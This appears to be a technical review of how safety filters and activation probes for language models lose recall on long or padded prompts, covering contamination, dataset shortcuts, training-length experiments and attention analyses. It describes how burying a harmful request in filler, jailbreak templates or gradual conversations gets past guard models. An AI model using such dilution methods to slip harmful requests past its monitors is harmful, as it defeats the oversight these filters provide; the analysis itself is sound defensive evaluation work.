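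| | Long version flagged | Long version missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short version flagged | 124 | 46 | 170 |
| Short version missed | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose verdict changed:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Here $b = 46$ is the number of prompts the filter caught only in the short version, and $c = 6$ is the number it caught only in the long version. The result is 30.8, whereas a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time if length made no difference. Pairing also narrows the margin of error on the gap from 8 points to about 6.5.

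The benefit is more obvious in a small test. Say a filter catches 42 of 50 short prompts, and 36 of the same 50 with filler. Treated as separate samples, the 12-point gap has a margin of 16 points and could be chance. But if the filter caught all 36 in both versions, six verdicts changed, all from caught to missed. If either direction were equally likely, all six would go the same way only once in 32 tests. (With so few changes, a tester should use this exact calculation and not the formula.)

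### Contamination and the test of ten filters

A test set is contaminated if the filter was trained on its prompts, so the filter's score partly reflects memorisation. Contamination can create a false gap in recall between short and long prompts. If the short prompts come from public datasets that the filter trained on and the long ones are new, recall on the short prompts is inflated. Creating the long prompts by adding filler to the short ones doesn't fully solve this, because a filter may have memorised a short prompt but fail to recognise it inside the filler.

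Contamination is one possible reason for Qwen3Guard's large fall in Young's test of ten filters. The table compares Qwen3Guard with four of the other filters, and the last column shows false alarms on all the harmless prompts.

| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 9% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 3% |
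| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 34% |

Young's margin of error for the new prompts is 8.2 points, so chance can't explain Qwen3Guard's 57-point fall. Young suggests that the last two filters may be better choices against new attacks because their accuracy fell least. But they also had by far the most false alarms, and 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would score 93% on them. Granite Guardian would lose about 5 of its 6.5 points from the change in label mix alone, so its small drop is weak evidence that it generalises well.

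Prompt length almost certainly doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's fall. Young doesn't report prompt lengths, but the new prompts printed in the paper are 8 to 37 words long. The public set includes 500 jailbreaks from the collection described in *Do Anything Now*, which are much longer on average. The new prompts were therefore probably shorter than many of the public ones, so the test doesn't support the claim that filters fail on long prompts.

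Many of the new prompts are framed professionally, which fits the subtlety claim better, but some of the misses may be disagreements about policy. One printed example is a customer asking for a late refund after a death in the family, which few harm policies would cover.

Young acknowledges that the test can't prove contamination. Stronger evidence would come from testing on new prompts that match the public ones in topic, length, label mix and how overt the harm is. If accuracy still fell sharply on the new prompts, contamination would be a much more likely explanation.

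### Holding out whole datasets

A filter can also score too well without training on any of the test prompts. Prompts from one dataset often share a format or writing style. If all the prompts in a dataset are harmful, a filter can classify them correctly by learning their shared format or style.

Fomin measured this with 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts, covering both manipulation and harmful requests. The usual method, cross-validation, splits the pooled prompts at random, so every dataset appears in both training and test data. Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn, training a probe on the others and testing it on the one held out. For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Across four language models, holding out whole datasets lowered AUROC by 0.080 to 0.165.

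On six datasets with their own test sets, the probe's accuracy was 1 to 25 points lower when it had trained on no data from that source. The probe caught 91% of the prompts in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests.

A simple classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from using the model's activations, with 96.6% accuracy compared with about 6% for guessing. Eleven of the datasets have only one label, so knowing the dataset is enough to predict the label for their prompts. But accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mix of labels. Fomin doesn't claim that dataset shortcuts cause the fall, because removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed AUROC by only 0.1 points.

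These results come from probes that Fomin trained, and may not carry over to large guard models. The study also didn't control for prompt length, so some of the performance loss on held-out datasets could be due to prompts that were longer or shorter than those in the training data.

Few datasets contain long prompts, so the long harmful prompts in a test may all come from one collection. Low recall on them could then be due to length or to something else about that collection. A tester should use at least two or three sources in every length bin and report recall for each source.

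Someone testing a finished filter can't retrain it with one dataset held out, so they have to use prompts the developer couldn't have had, such as those in datasets published after the filter's release. A developer can remove overlapping prompts from the test set. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* dropped any Aegis 2.0 test prompt that matched one of the filter's stored examples or had the same first 200 characters as one.

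Thresholds chosen on one dataset also work poorly on others. In Fomin's test, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets. Operators therefore have good reason to set thresholds using harmless text from their own traffic.

Some operators aren't allowed to read that traffic, so they can't label it. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a second model to estimate whether each of a filter's decisions is correct, and tests it by holding out whole datasets. The estimates were useful for picking out doubtful decisions, but less useful for estimating a filter's overall accuracy. Operators still need some labelled long prompts to measure recall on them.

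### A checklist for claims about length

These questions apply both to claims that a filter works on long prompts and to claims that it fails. Either kind of claim is hard to interpret without answers to the first three.

- How long are the harmful prompts in each bin, in words or tokens, and do they fit in the filter's window?
- What is the false alarm rate in each bin? A test with no long harmless texts can't give one.
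- How many different harmful prompts does each bin contain, not counting extra versions of the same prompt?
- Did the tester match false alarm rates across bins, or run the filter at one fixed setting?
- What share of outputs was unreadable at each length, and how did the tester count them?
- If the short and long prompts are versions of each other, did the tester use a paired test?
- Are the long prompts padded or naturally long? For padded ones, look for the harmful share, the position of the harmful passage and the kind of filler.
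- Is the harm equally explicit in the short and long prompts?
- Did people check that the long versions still deserve their labels?
- Could the filter have trained on the test prompts, or on others from the same datasets?
- Does each bin draw on more than one source?
- If the claim is that short training examples cause the failure, did anyone train the same filter on longer ones and compare?

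## Testing whether short training examples cause the failure

Filters miss more harm in long texts, and the public data for training and testing them is mostly short, but neither fact proves that short training examples cause the misses. To test this, a developer has to change only the length of the training examples.

### The experiment that would settle it

The developer trains the same model three times, on short examples, on long examples and on an even mix of the two, and tests all three filters in every length bin. The training sets should have the same number of examples and the same content. The easiest way to do this is to start with, say, 10,000 short labelled passages and make the long examples by surrounding each passage with harmless filler. Using naturally long prompts instead would change the topics and writing style along with the length.

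The harmless passages need the same padding as the harmful ones, or the filter could learn to label texts by their length. The test texts need different padding from the training texts, because a filter trained on passages inside Wikipedia articles might only learn to ignore Wikipedia. Two training runs on identical data can produce different filters, so the developer should repeat each run a few times.

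Suppose the filter trained on short examples catches 85% of short harmful texts and 40% of long ones, with false alarm rates matched. If the filter trained on the mix catches 85% of short ones and 80% of long ones, short training examples caused most of the 45-point gap. If it still catches only 40% of long texts, something else caused the gap, perhaps the context window. If the filter trained only on long texts does badly on short ones, filters need training examples similar in length to the texts they will check.

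Four published studies come close in different ways, but each leaves something out.

| Study | What differs in training | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* | Short, long or mixed reference examples | Short and long examples with the same content |
| *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* | The same kind of probe with and without long training prompts | Naturally long attacks |
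| *AprielGuard* | Nothing: one filter, with training sequences of up to 32,000 tokens | A version trained only on short examples |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Simpler or more adversarial prompts | Long inputs |

### Short and long reference examples in kNNGuard

kNNGuard needs no training, so the length of its examples is easy to change. It stores 50 harmful and 50 harmless reference prompts and labels a new prompt by the references nearest to it. One branch of the filter compares the activations that a language model computes at the last token of each prompt. The other compares prompts using the small encoder that reads only their first 256 tokens.

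The activation branch works through nine of the model's layers. In each layer it finds the 13 nearest references and calculates a score:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{d_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful reference and 0 for a harmless one, and $d_i$ is the reference's distance from the new prompt, so closer references count more. The branch then averages the nine scores, giving more weight to layers where the harmful and harmless references are further apart.

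Niccolò Ronchetti's *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* tested whether short examples cause the failure, using Aegis 2.0 and two language models of about 4 billion parameters. The short references had at most 256 tokens and the long ones had more than 512. The table gives the activation branch's average AUROC for the two models.

| References | Prompts up to 256 tokens | 257 to 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
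|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.742 | 0.682 | 0.554 |
| Half short, half long | Not given | 0.716 | 0.672 |
| Long | Not tested | 0.782 | 0.722 |
| Long, with window pooling | Not tested | 0.808 | 0.828 |

With short references, the branch was barely better than guessing on prompts over 1,000 tokens. Long references recovered about nine tenths of the lost performance. The mixed and short sets each had 100 references, so the improvement didn't depend on having more examples. On short prompts, though, the mixed set slightly lowered the AUROC of the complete filter, which combines both branches, from about 0.78 to 0.75.

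Ronchetti used the long references only for prompts longer than 256 tokens, so the test doesn't show how badly they would do on shorter prompts.

The encoder's results suggest that the long references differed from the short ones in more than length. The encoder cuts every text off at 256 tokens, so it processes no more of a 2,000-token reference than of a 256-token one. Yet switching from short to long references raised its AUROC on long prompts from 0.785 to 0.894, a gain almost two thirds as large as the activation branch's. Many short references probably have far fewer than 256 tokens, so some difference in length remains. But the long references may also have helped because their topics and wording were more like those of the long test prompts.

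This is quite likely in Aegis 2.0. Its prompts average about 45 words, so prompts of over 1,000 tokens must be rare, and several may come from the same source or template. Ronchetti removed test prompts that matched a reference exactly or shared its first 200 characters, but prompts from the same template can start differently. Padding the short references with harmless filler would show how much of the gain comes from length.

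Window pooling scores the activations at every 256th token, instead of only the last token, and averages the two highest scores. With the same references, this raised AUROC on long prompts from 0.722 to 0.828, so how a filter scores a long prompt matters as well as the length of its examples. The audit tested pooling only with long references. If pooling worked just as well with short references, long examples might not be necessary.

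Longer references helped much less on the audit's second task, checking whether an answer agrees with a retrieved document. On inputs over 1,000 tokens, they raised the activation branch's AUROC only from 0.556 to 0.607, and pooling brought it back down to 0.562. On medium inputs, the mixed references raised AUROC from 0.710 to 0.853, but using only long references lowered it to 0.649.

The answer comes at the end of each input, so the activations at earlier tokens can't show whether the answer is right. The filter has to compare two distant parts of the text, as it would to detect harm that is apparent only when several messages are read together. Training on long examples may help less with detecting that kind of harm than with detecting harm that is apparent from any part of the prompt.

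Ronchetti also measured how much activations shift with input length on this second task. For one of the models, the average activations of the short references used as "allowed" examples had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with those of new short inputs of the same kind, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.18 for medium inputs and 0.26 for long ones. A shift like this would make short references a poor guide to longer prompts. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the branch did better on medium inputs than on long ones even though the activations for medium inputs had shifted further. Some of the shift may also reflect subject matter, since the short references came from one dataset and the long ones from two others.

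Reference examples also differ somewhat from training examples. A guard model is trained on tens of thousands of texts and could learn rules that hold at any length, which a vote among 13 neighbours can't do.

### Why the first 256 tokens can be enough

With short references, the encoder had an AUROC of 0.785 on the long prompts, while the activation branch, which had access to the whole text, had 0.554. This seems odd because the long prompts are four to twenty-five times as long as the part the encoder reads.

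The reason is that these naturally long prompts contain signs of harm throughout, so the first 256 tokens distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as the middle or final 256 do. A 2,000-token request for violent content is usually about violence from start to finish, so any part of it reveals the topic.

With long references, a different encoder that could process the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.847, compared with 0.894 for the encoder that processed only the first 256 tokens. The two encoders differ in other ways, but the result at least shows that cutting off the text did little damage here.

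So a filter like this can pass a test on naturally long prompts and still miss a single harmful sentence in a contract. One way to check a set of long prompts is to score the first, middle and last parts of each prompt separately. If each part alone is enough to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, the set doesn't test whether a filter can find harm in a long text.

The encoder's scores also give a rough idea of how noisy these numbers are. The runs with the two language models used the same encoder, but with short references it scored 0.811 in one and 0.758 in the other, presumably because the runs used different samples of prompts. Differences of a few hundredths between rows of the table above are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

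### Training data and architecture in the Gemini probes

The strongest evidence on a trained classifier comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, in which a Google DeepMind team trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of the probes without long prompts. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, a range that includes most prompts classed as long in other studies.

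The team made the long test prompts by putting short requests before, after or among large amounts of computer code. The harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. The results are therefore about finding one short request in a huge text.

| Probe | Long prompts in training? | Recall, short attacks | Recall, long attacks | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | No | 86% | 1% | 0.5% |
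| Attention | No | 90% | 12% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Yes | 91% | 99% | 1.2% |
| Attention, then highest scores | No | 92% | 100% | 44% |
| Attention in short windows | No | 91% | 97% | 1.2% |

An attention probe computes a score $v_j$ for each token and takes a weighted average, with weights that also depend on the activations. With one set of weights, the formula is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{a_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

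where a higher $a_j$ gives token $j$ more influence. Some invented numbers show how this can work on short prompts and fail on long ones. Say a harmful request has 50 tokens, each with 100 times the weight of an ordinary token. Next to 50 ordinary tokens, the request gets 99% of the total weight. Next to 900,000, it gets about 0.6%, and the average is almost entirely about the code. To get back to 99%, each harmful token would need about 1.8 million times the weight of an ordinary one. A probe can learn weights like that, but short training prompts give it no reason to.

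Comparing the two attention rows in the table is close to a decisive test. Adding long training prompts raised recall on long attacks from 12% to 99%, while recall on short attacks stayed about the same. Short training data therefore seems to be a cause of the misses for this type of probe.

This result has two caveats. The team set each probe's threshold on short prompts, and the probe trained without long prompts had a false alarm rate of 0.0% on long ones, so a lower threshold for long prompts might have caught some of the attacks it missed. (The paper's text says this probe flags too much on long inputs, but its results show the opposite.) The long training prompts may also have looked much like the long test prompts. If so, the probe could have learned to skip over this sort of code without getting better at long texts in general.

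Changing the architecture worked almost as well as changing the data. One new design gives each token several scores, takes the highest score in each set, and adds them up. Harmless filler can't lower a maximum, so the probe caught every long attack. But each extra token is another chance for an accidental high score, and the probe also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. For further tests, the team chose a design that averages scores within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. This reduces the effect of an accidental high score at one token, and false alarms dropped to 1.2%.

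That probe caught 97% of long attacks without any long training prompts. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 230 long attacks, so the difference between 97% and 99% would be only a few prompts. Training on short prompts led a probe that averages over the entire input to fail, but did little harm to one that looks at small pieces. Training on long prompts also required 22 times the resources, which is why the team preferred a new architecture.

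The team also gave ordinary Gemini models written instructions to detect attacks, without training them on labelled attacks for the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 94% of long attacks. The smaller Flash-Lite caught 89% of short attacks but 45% of long ones, so a filter can do much worse on long attacks even when it was never trained on short examples for the task.

Neither remedy helped the filters much in catching less obvious harm. The test included conversations that start innocently and turn malicious over several messages, and short attack requests that a language model had rewritten as stories.

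| Probe | Recall, gradual conversations | Recall, requests in stories |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, no long training prompts | 64% | 57% |
| Attention, long training prompts | 71% | 65% |
| Attention in short windows | 74% | 58% |

All three probes missed at least a quarter of the gradual conversations, even though they had been trained on conversations of that kind. A probe that catches nearly every explicit request in 900,000 tokens of code may still miss harm that builds up over a few messages.

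Most of the failure on long prompts does not show in the team's combined error score. The score is 3.5% for the attention probe trained without long data and 2.4% for the one trained with it. The gap is small because the score weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting may be sensible when attacks are rare, but a reader who looked only at the combined score could easily overlook that a probe misses 88% of long attacks.

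### AprielGuard's long training sequences

The filter in *AprielGuard* caught 96% of the harmful texts in its long test. Of the 282 texts in that test, 164 were in the shortest range, 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, and 79 had 24,000 to 32,000. The developers report only the combined result, and the upper ranges have so few texts that a moderate drop in recall there would be hard to detect.

They also compared several filters on a second dataset of their own, which contains 4,326 records of AI agents using tools to carry out tasks. Some records are as long as 32,000 tokens. The table compares the results with those on public safety benchmarks, whose examples are mostly short.

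| Filter | Recall, public | False alarms, public | Recall, agent records | False alarms, agent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 89% | 11% | 77% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 86% | 14% | 46% | 2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 90% | 15% | 28% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 94% | 18% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68% | 5% | 23% | 5% |

AprielGuard's recall fell by 12 points, while the other filters lost between 40 and 69. This gap is consistent with long training examples helping, but AprielGuard had other advantages on this test. Its training data also includes agent records, and a filter that had never seen a log of tool calls might do badly even on a short one. AprielGuard's developers also wrote the test and chose its categories of harm.

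The developers could separate these explanations by training a second version on the same examples, shortened to 1,000 tokens with the harmful parts kept, and running both versions on both tests. If the second version did equally well on long texts, the subject matter of the training data would explain the good detection. AprielGuard's current results show that good detection at 32,000 tokens is possible, but they don't show what made it possible.

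### Simple and adversarial training prompts

However, Sreedhar and colleagues found that the choice of training prompts made little difference, which seems to be evidence against short examples causing the failure. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two datasets, adding written reasoning from a larger model to both. WildGuardMix has more jailbreaks and role-play, and Aegis 2.0 has simpler prompts. The table gives F1 for prompts. Random variation could produce a difference of about one point.

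| Training data | WildGuard test | Aegis 2.0 test | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, all | 88.2% | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| Aegis 2.0, all | 83.4% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| WildGuardMix, 5,000 examples | 86.9% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| Aegis 2.0, 5,000 examples | 87.0% | 84.4% | 85.1% |

The averages are nearly equal, but the filters trained on the full datasets performed differently on each test. Each did better than the other on the test set from its own source, and the one trained on simpler prompts was almost 5 points behind on the WildGuard test. That gap disappeared when the filters were trained on 5,000 examples from each source. Training on more of the simple prompts apparently made the filter worse at the adversarial ones, so the comparison depends on the amount of data as well as the kind.

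The team says written reasoning makes filters less sensitive to the type of training prompt. The evidence is thin. They never trained the same Llama model on Aegis 2.0 without reasoning, so there is no baseline. They also say that the original WildGuard filter, which doesn't reason, slightly outperformed the original Aegis 2.0 filter, but in their results the Aegis filter has the higher overall average, 83.7% against 83.2%.

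These results don't test the claim about length, because the length audit above found short average prompts in all five test sets and the study doesn't break down its results by prompt length. The examples in both training datasets are probably short too, so swapping one dataset for the other doesn't compare short training examples with long ones. The findings are still relevant to the claim about subtlety, since they suggest that a filter can learn to handle adversarial wording from fairly plain examples.

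### When a filter learns length itself

Training data can also cause failures on long texts when length predicts the label. If most harmful examples are short and most long examples are harmless, a filter can lower its training error by treating long texts as harmless. It would then miss long harmful texts even if it had been trained on thousands of long examples.

Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023) created this problem on purpose in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*. From one of their datasets, Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, they kept only positive reviews of up to 127 tokens and negative reviews longer than that. They then trained an encoder to label the reviews as positive or negative. It got every review right when the test set had the same pattern, and every review wrong when the test set reversed it, with long positive reviews and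 short negative ones.

Real datasets rarely separate the labels so neatly, so they repeated the experiment with partial overlap between the lengths of the two groups.

| Overlap in length | Accuracy, normal test | Same pattern as training | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (original data) | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% | 43% |
| 25% | 64% | 100% | 19% |
| 0% | 56% | 100% | 0% |

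Halfway down the table, the encoder does worse than guessing on the reversed test, even though half of the length range is shared. A developer who tests only on data with the same pattern as the training data sees a score of 99% and has no reason to suspect a problem.

The encoder could learn the task properly once it could no longer rely on length. Baillargeon and Lamontagne removed the reviews whose lengths occurred in only one of the two groups and trained it again. With 25% overlap, this raised accuracy on the normal test from 64.5% to 97.5%, even though it left less training data. These are single training runs on reviews and similar texts, not safety data. But four encoders, including one designed for long documents, showed the same behaviour, and nothing about the mechanism is specific to reviews.

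This means that adding long documents to a safety filter's training data could make the filter miss more long harmful texts. Long harmless documents are easier to find than long harmful ones, so a developer might add 10,000 contracts and articles, all labelled harmless. The filter could then learn to treat length as a sign that a text is harmless. AprielGuard's training data could have a mild version of this problem, because its conversations are safe more often than its standalone prompts, but the filter's high recall on long texts suggests that the effect was small.

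Length alone probably doesn't explain most of the misses in the padding test by Chen and colleagues. Their filters still caught about two thirds of very long texts made entirely of repeated harmful passages. A filter that treated long texts as harmless would have missed those too.

### Filters that miss short, direct requests

The reverse can also happen. Jailbreak prompts are often long, so a filter trained mostly on jailbreaks could learn to associate harm with length or elaborate framing, and then miss a harmful request stated plainly in ten words.

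*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post from the AI safety organisation CeSIA, reports similar results from tests in early 2025. The researchers gave several filters harmless, borderline and harmful questions, both directly and inside jailbreaks. Some filters flagged anything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, but often passed harmful questions asked directly. ProtectAI's LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard caught none of the direct harmful questions in some of the most dangerous categories, such as malware. The test has 330 direct harmful questions in 11 categories, so each category probably has only about 30, but catching none of 30 is still a clear failure.

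It is less clear whether this is a failure of training. Some of these filters look only for manipulation, which a direct question doesn't contain. The researchers reply that an operator needs protection from both manipulation and direct harmful questions. That is a fair point about choosing a filter, but it doesn't show that the filter learned the wrong thing. Flagging the hot chocolate request is better evidence of a shortcut, although the jailbreak template in that request is a real sign of manipulation.

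The researchers also didn't measure length. A jailbreak template both lengthens a question and adds unusual wording, and a filter could be reacting to either. A tester can separate the two effects by putting the same questions into ordinary text as long as the template. If the filter still flags the hot chocolate recipe, it is probably responding to length. If it flags the recipe only in the template, it has learned to recognise the wording of jailbreaks, and training on a wider range of lengths wouldn't help it catch direct requests.

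## Tracing the loss of detection inside a filter

A filter can miss a harmful passage in a long text in three ways. In truncation, the passage lies outside the filter's window, so the filter never processes it. In dilution, the filter processes the passage but gives it too little weight relative to the rest of the text. In drift, the model represents long texts so differently from short ones that what it learned on short texts no longer works. The three can't be told apart from the filter's output alone, because in each case it labels a harmful text harmless.

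### A check for each cause

A tester can start with four texts: a short one and a long one that contain the harmful passage, and a copy of each with the passage replaced by harmless words. For each text, the tester subtracts the filter's raw score for "harmless" from its raw score for "harmful". This difference is more useful than a probability, which hardly changes when it is close to 0 or 1. The filter flags a text when the difference is positive. The scores below are invented.

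| | With the passage | Without it | Effect of the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | +3 | −3 | 6 |
| Long text, truncation | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Long text, dilution | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Long text, drift | −1 | −7 | 6 |

If truncation removes the passage, swapping it does not change the filter's output. The tester can confirm truncation by counting the tokens that come before the passage, including the filter's own instructions. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* did this for its second task, where a question and answer follow a retrieved document. The encoder's 256-token limit cut off the question and answer in 61% to 66% of medium inputs and in all of the long ones.

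With dilution, the passage still has an effect, but a smaller one. A tester who can see inside the filter can check for this by keeping the model fixed and changing only how the filter combines its evidence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* makes this comparison. The linear probe that caught only 1% of long attacks averaged its scores over all tokens. The same kind of probe caught 98% when it used the highest running average over nearby tokens instead. The activations still contained the evidence, but averaging over the whole text had diluted it. However, false alarms on long prompts also rose from 0.5% to 13.6%, so some of the gain came from flagging more prompts overall. Filtering the text in pieces is a poor diagnostic because it could help with any of the three causes.

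Drift is harder to identify. In the table, it lowers every long text's score by the same amount, so the passage still has its full effect and only the threshold is wrong. But drift could also shrink the passage's effect, which would produce the same scores as dilution. To tell them apart, the tester has to compare the average activations of harmless texts at different lengths, as the kNNGuard audit did. Even a large difference between those averages doesn't prove that drift causes the misses.

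That audit cites *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) for the claim that activations shift with length, but the paper's main result is that probes can use length and position as shortcuts. Kale and Vishwanath studied probes that look for malicious instructions planted in the emails and files an AI agent reads. In the usual test of such probes, seven numbers describing text lengths and position in the conversation were enough for an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, without any activations. When they compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the planted instruction, ordinary probes flagged a median of 80% of the harmless versions. A check for drift needs harmless copies matched in this way, or the tester may mistake a shortcut for a shift in how the model represents harm.

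### Attention to the harmful passage

Language models move information between tokens through attention. Each layer has many attention heads, and at each token a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. The share that goes to a harmful passage $H$ is

$$a = \frac{\sum_{j \in H} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_j$ is the head's score for token $j$. As in an attention probe, every added token takes some of the weight, but one with a low score takes very little. The content of the filler therefore matters as well as its length.

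Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this by hiding a four-digit code in a text and asking small language models for it. With neutral filler, one model stayed at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler consisted of similar statements, some giving a different code for the same item, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Across 126,473 trials on five models, attention to the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much performance dropped, and length explained 2% to 8%.

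Guard models lose a lot of recall even with neutral filler. One possible reason is that Liu's question specifies the item to look for, whereas a guard model has to detect any kind of harm.

Chen and colleagues measured attention in six guard models: Llama Guard 3, two versions of NemotronGuard, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard. They added up the attention to the harmful passage from the last input token, where the model produces its verdict, and averaged it over all heads and layers. This attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words. Most of the lost attention went to the filler.

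The longest texts are 128 times as long as the shortest, so the passage's share of attention would have fallen about 128-fold if the models had spread their attention evenly. The models still largely picked out the passage.

In all six models, the average raw score for "harmful" minus that for "harmless" was also lower at 32,768 words. In several models, this difference fell below zero, where the verdict becomes "harmless".

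Neither measure fell systematically in the control made of repeated harmful passages. This is almost guaranteed for attention, because those texts contain nothing else to attend to except the instructions and formatting. The paper describes this control as showing no drop in recall, but average recall on it fell by 18 points across the larger group of filters. Either these six filters did better than the rest, or something besides attention to the passage causes some of the misses.

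### What the correlations can prove

Chen and colleagues tested whether attention, scores and recall are correlated, using 48 data points, one for each model at each length. All three tend to fall as texts get longer, so they would be correlated even if length were the only link between them. The team therefore also calculated partial correlations, which compare the measures after removing the part of each that the logarithm of length predicts.

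| | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and score difference | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Score difference and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

If attention affects recall only by changing the score, the last partial correlation should be roughly the product of the other two. That product is 0.54, close to the measured 0.56, so the figures fit the proposed chain from attention to score to verdict.

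They would fit other explanations just as well. A model might first recognise the passage as harmful, then attend to it more and give it a higher score. The extra attention would be a result of detection, so raising it wouldn't help.

The 48 points also come from only six models, and removing the effect of length doesn't remove the lasting differences between them. If PolyGuard attends more to harmful passages than Llama Guard 3 and also catches more of them at every length, that alone produces a positive correlation, even if changing the attention inside either model wouldn't affect detection. Calculating the correlations within each model would help. The 0.83 correlation also follows almost by definition, since the sign of the score difference normally determines the verdict. Chen and colleagues say the correlations are consistent with a causal chain but don't establish one.

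### Hiding parts of the text

Interventions are better evidence. In the first, the team took harmful texts of 8,192 to 32,768 words and controlled which parts the six models could attend to.

| Visible to the model | Share of texts flagged |
|---|---|
| The full text | 47.8% |
| Only the harmful passage | 70.2% |
| An equal amount of random filler, without the passage | 24.0% |

(Each version also includes the model's instructions and formatting.)

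Hiding the filler recovered 22 points of recall. This is good evidence that the models could still recognise many of the passages they had missed. Recall was still below the 79% that the same six models reached on 256-word texts, which contain some filler themselves.

In the third row, the passage is hidden and nothing harmful is visible, so 24.0% is a false alarm rate, not a detection rate. The row can't show whether shortening a text helps a filter find a harmful passage, because the passage is no longer there. Chen and colleagues nonetheless conclude from it that keeping the harmful passage matters and shortening the text doesn't. A fairer comparison would show the model the passage along with, say, 256 words of filler.

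The 24.0% is also surprisingly high, because the filler had passed a screening by several filters and these six models flagged only about 16% of harmless texts at 32,768 words. Masking may have disrupted the models' processing. The mask may instead have applied only to the last token, so that filler tokens after the passage could already have picked up information about the passage.

The 47.8% is puzzling for a similar reason. In the main test, the same models averaged about 53% recall at 4,096 words, 40% at 16,384 and 29% at 32,768, so their average over the three longest lengths should be 41% at most. The masking test may have used a different selection of texts, or taken verdicts from the scores instead of the written output. The comparison between the rows still holds if all three rows come from the same texts, but the 47.8% shouldn't be read as these models' usual recall.

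Researchers also disagree about what masking measures. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) hid all irrelevant tokens from general language models but left the relevant ones at their original distance from the question. Accuracy still dropped, and they concluded that length by itself hurts performance.

Liu got a similar drop on general-knowledge questions but disagrees about the reason. In the code-finding task, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered one model's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy at all. Liu attributes the drop to the huge gap that masking leaves between positions, which models never encounter in training. If Chen and colleagues' masking leaves the same gap, the 70.2% figure underestimates how well the models can judge the passages. Running each passage alone, as an ordinary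 short input, would easily settle this.

Another result from Du and colleagues is harder to dismiss. With visible filler, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could recite the relevant text word for word in 970 of 1,000 problems extended to 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%. Three of the six guard models are fine-tuned from it. A guard model might likewise find the harmful passage but judge it less well because the text is long, and measuring attention wouldn't reveal that.

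### Amplifying selected heads

The second intervention changes attention directly. Chen and colleagues first looked for heads that single out the harmful passage, using the ratio

$$\sigma = \frac{\text{attention to the passage} \,/\, \text{tokens in the passage}}{\text{attention to the filler} \,/\, \text{tokens in the filler}}$$

For example, if a head gives 2% of its attention to a 50-token passage and 40% to 40,000 tokens of filler, each passage token gets 40 times as much attention as a filler token. The team ranked the heads at every length and selected the 5% with the best average rank. Most of these heads are in the middle and later layers.

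They then multiplied the last token's attention to the passage in those heads by 2, 4 or 8 and rescaled the weights to add up to 1. Multiplying by 8 raises a 10% share of a head's attention to about 47%. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively, with gains in all six models. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

This is the most direct evidence that attention to the passage affects the verdict, because nothing else about the input changed. But the eightfold boost recovered less than a third of what hiding the filler did, even though it was larger than the average three- to fivefold loss of attention. The boost applied to one token in 5% of the heads, so the rest of the loss in detection may come from other heads or from earlier tokens. It may also have causes other than attention.

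The random heads are a weak control because most of them give the passage so little attention that multiplying it by 8 still leaves very little. Heads that receive the same total increase in attention would be a better match. The team also ran the test only on harmful texts. Boosting attention to a harmless passage might make the models flag it more often too, in which case some of the 6.4 points would come with more false alarms.

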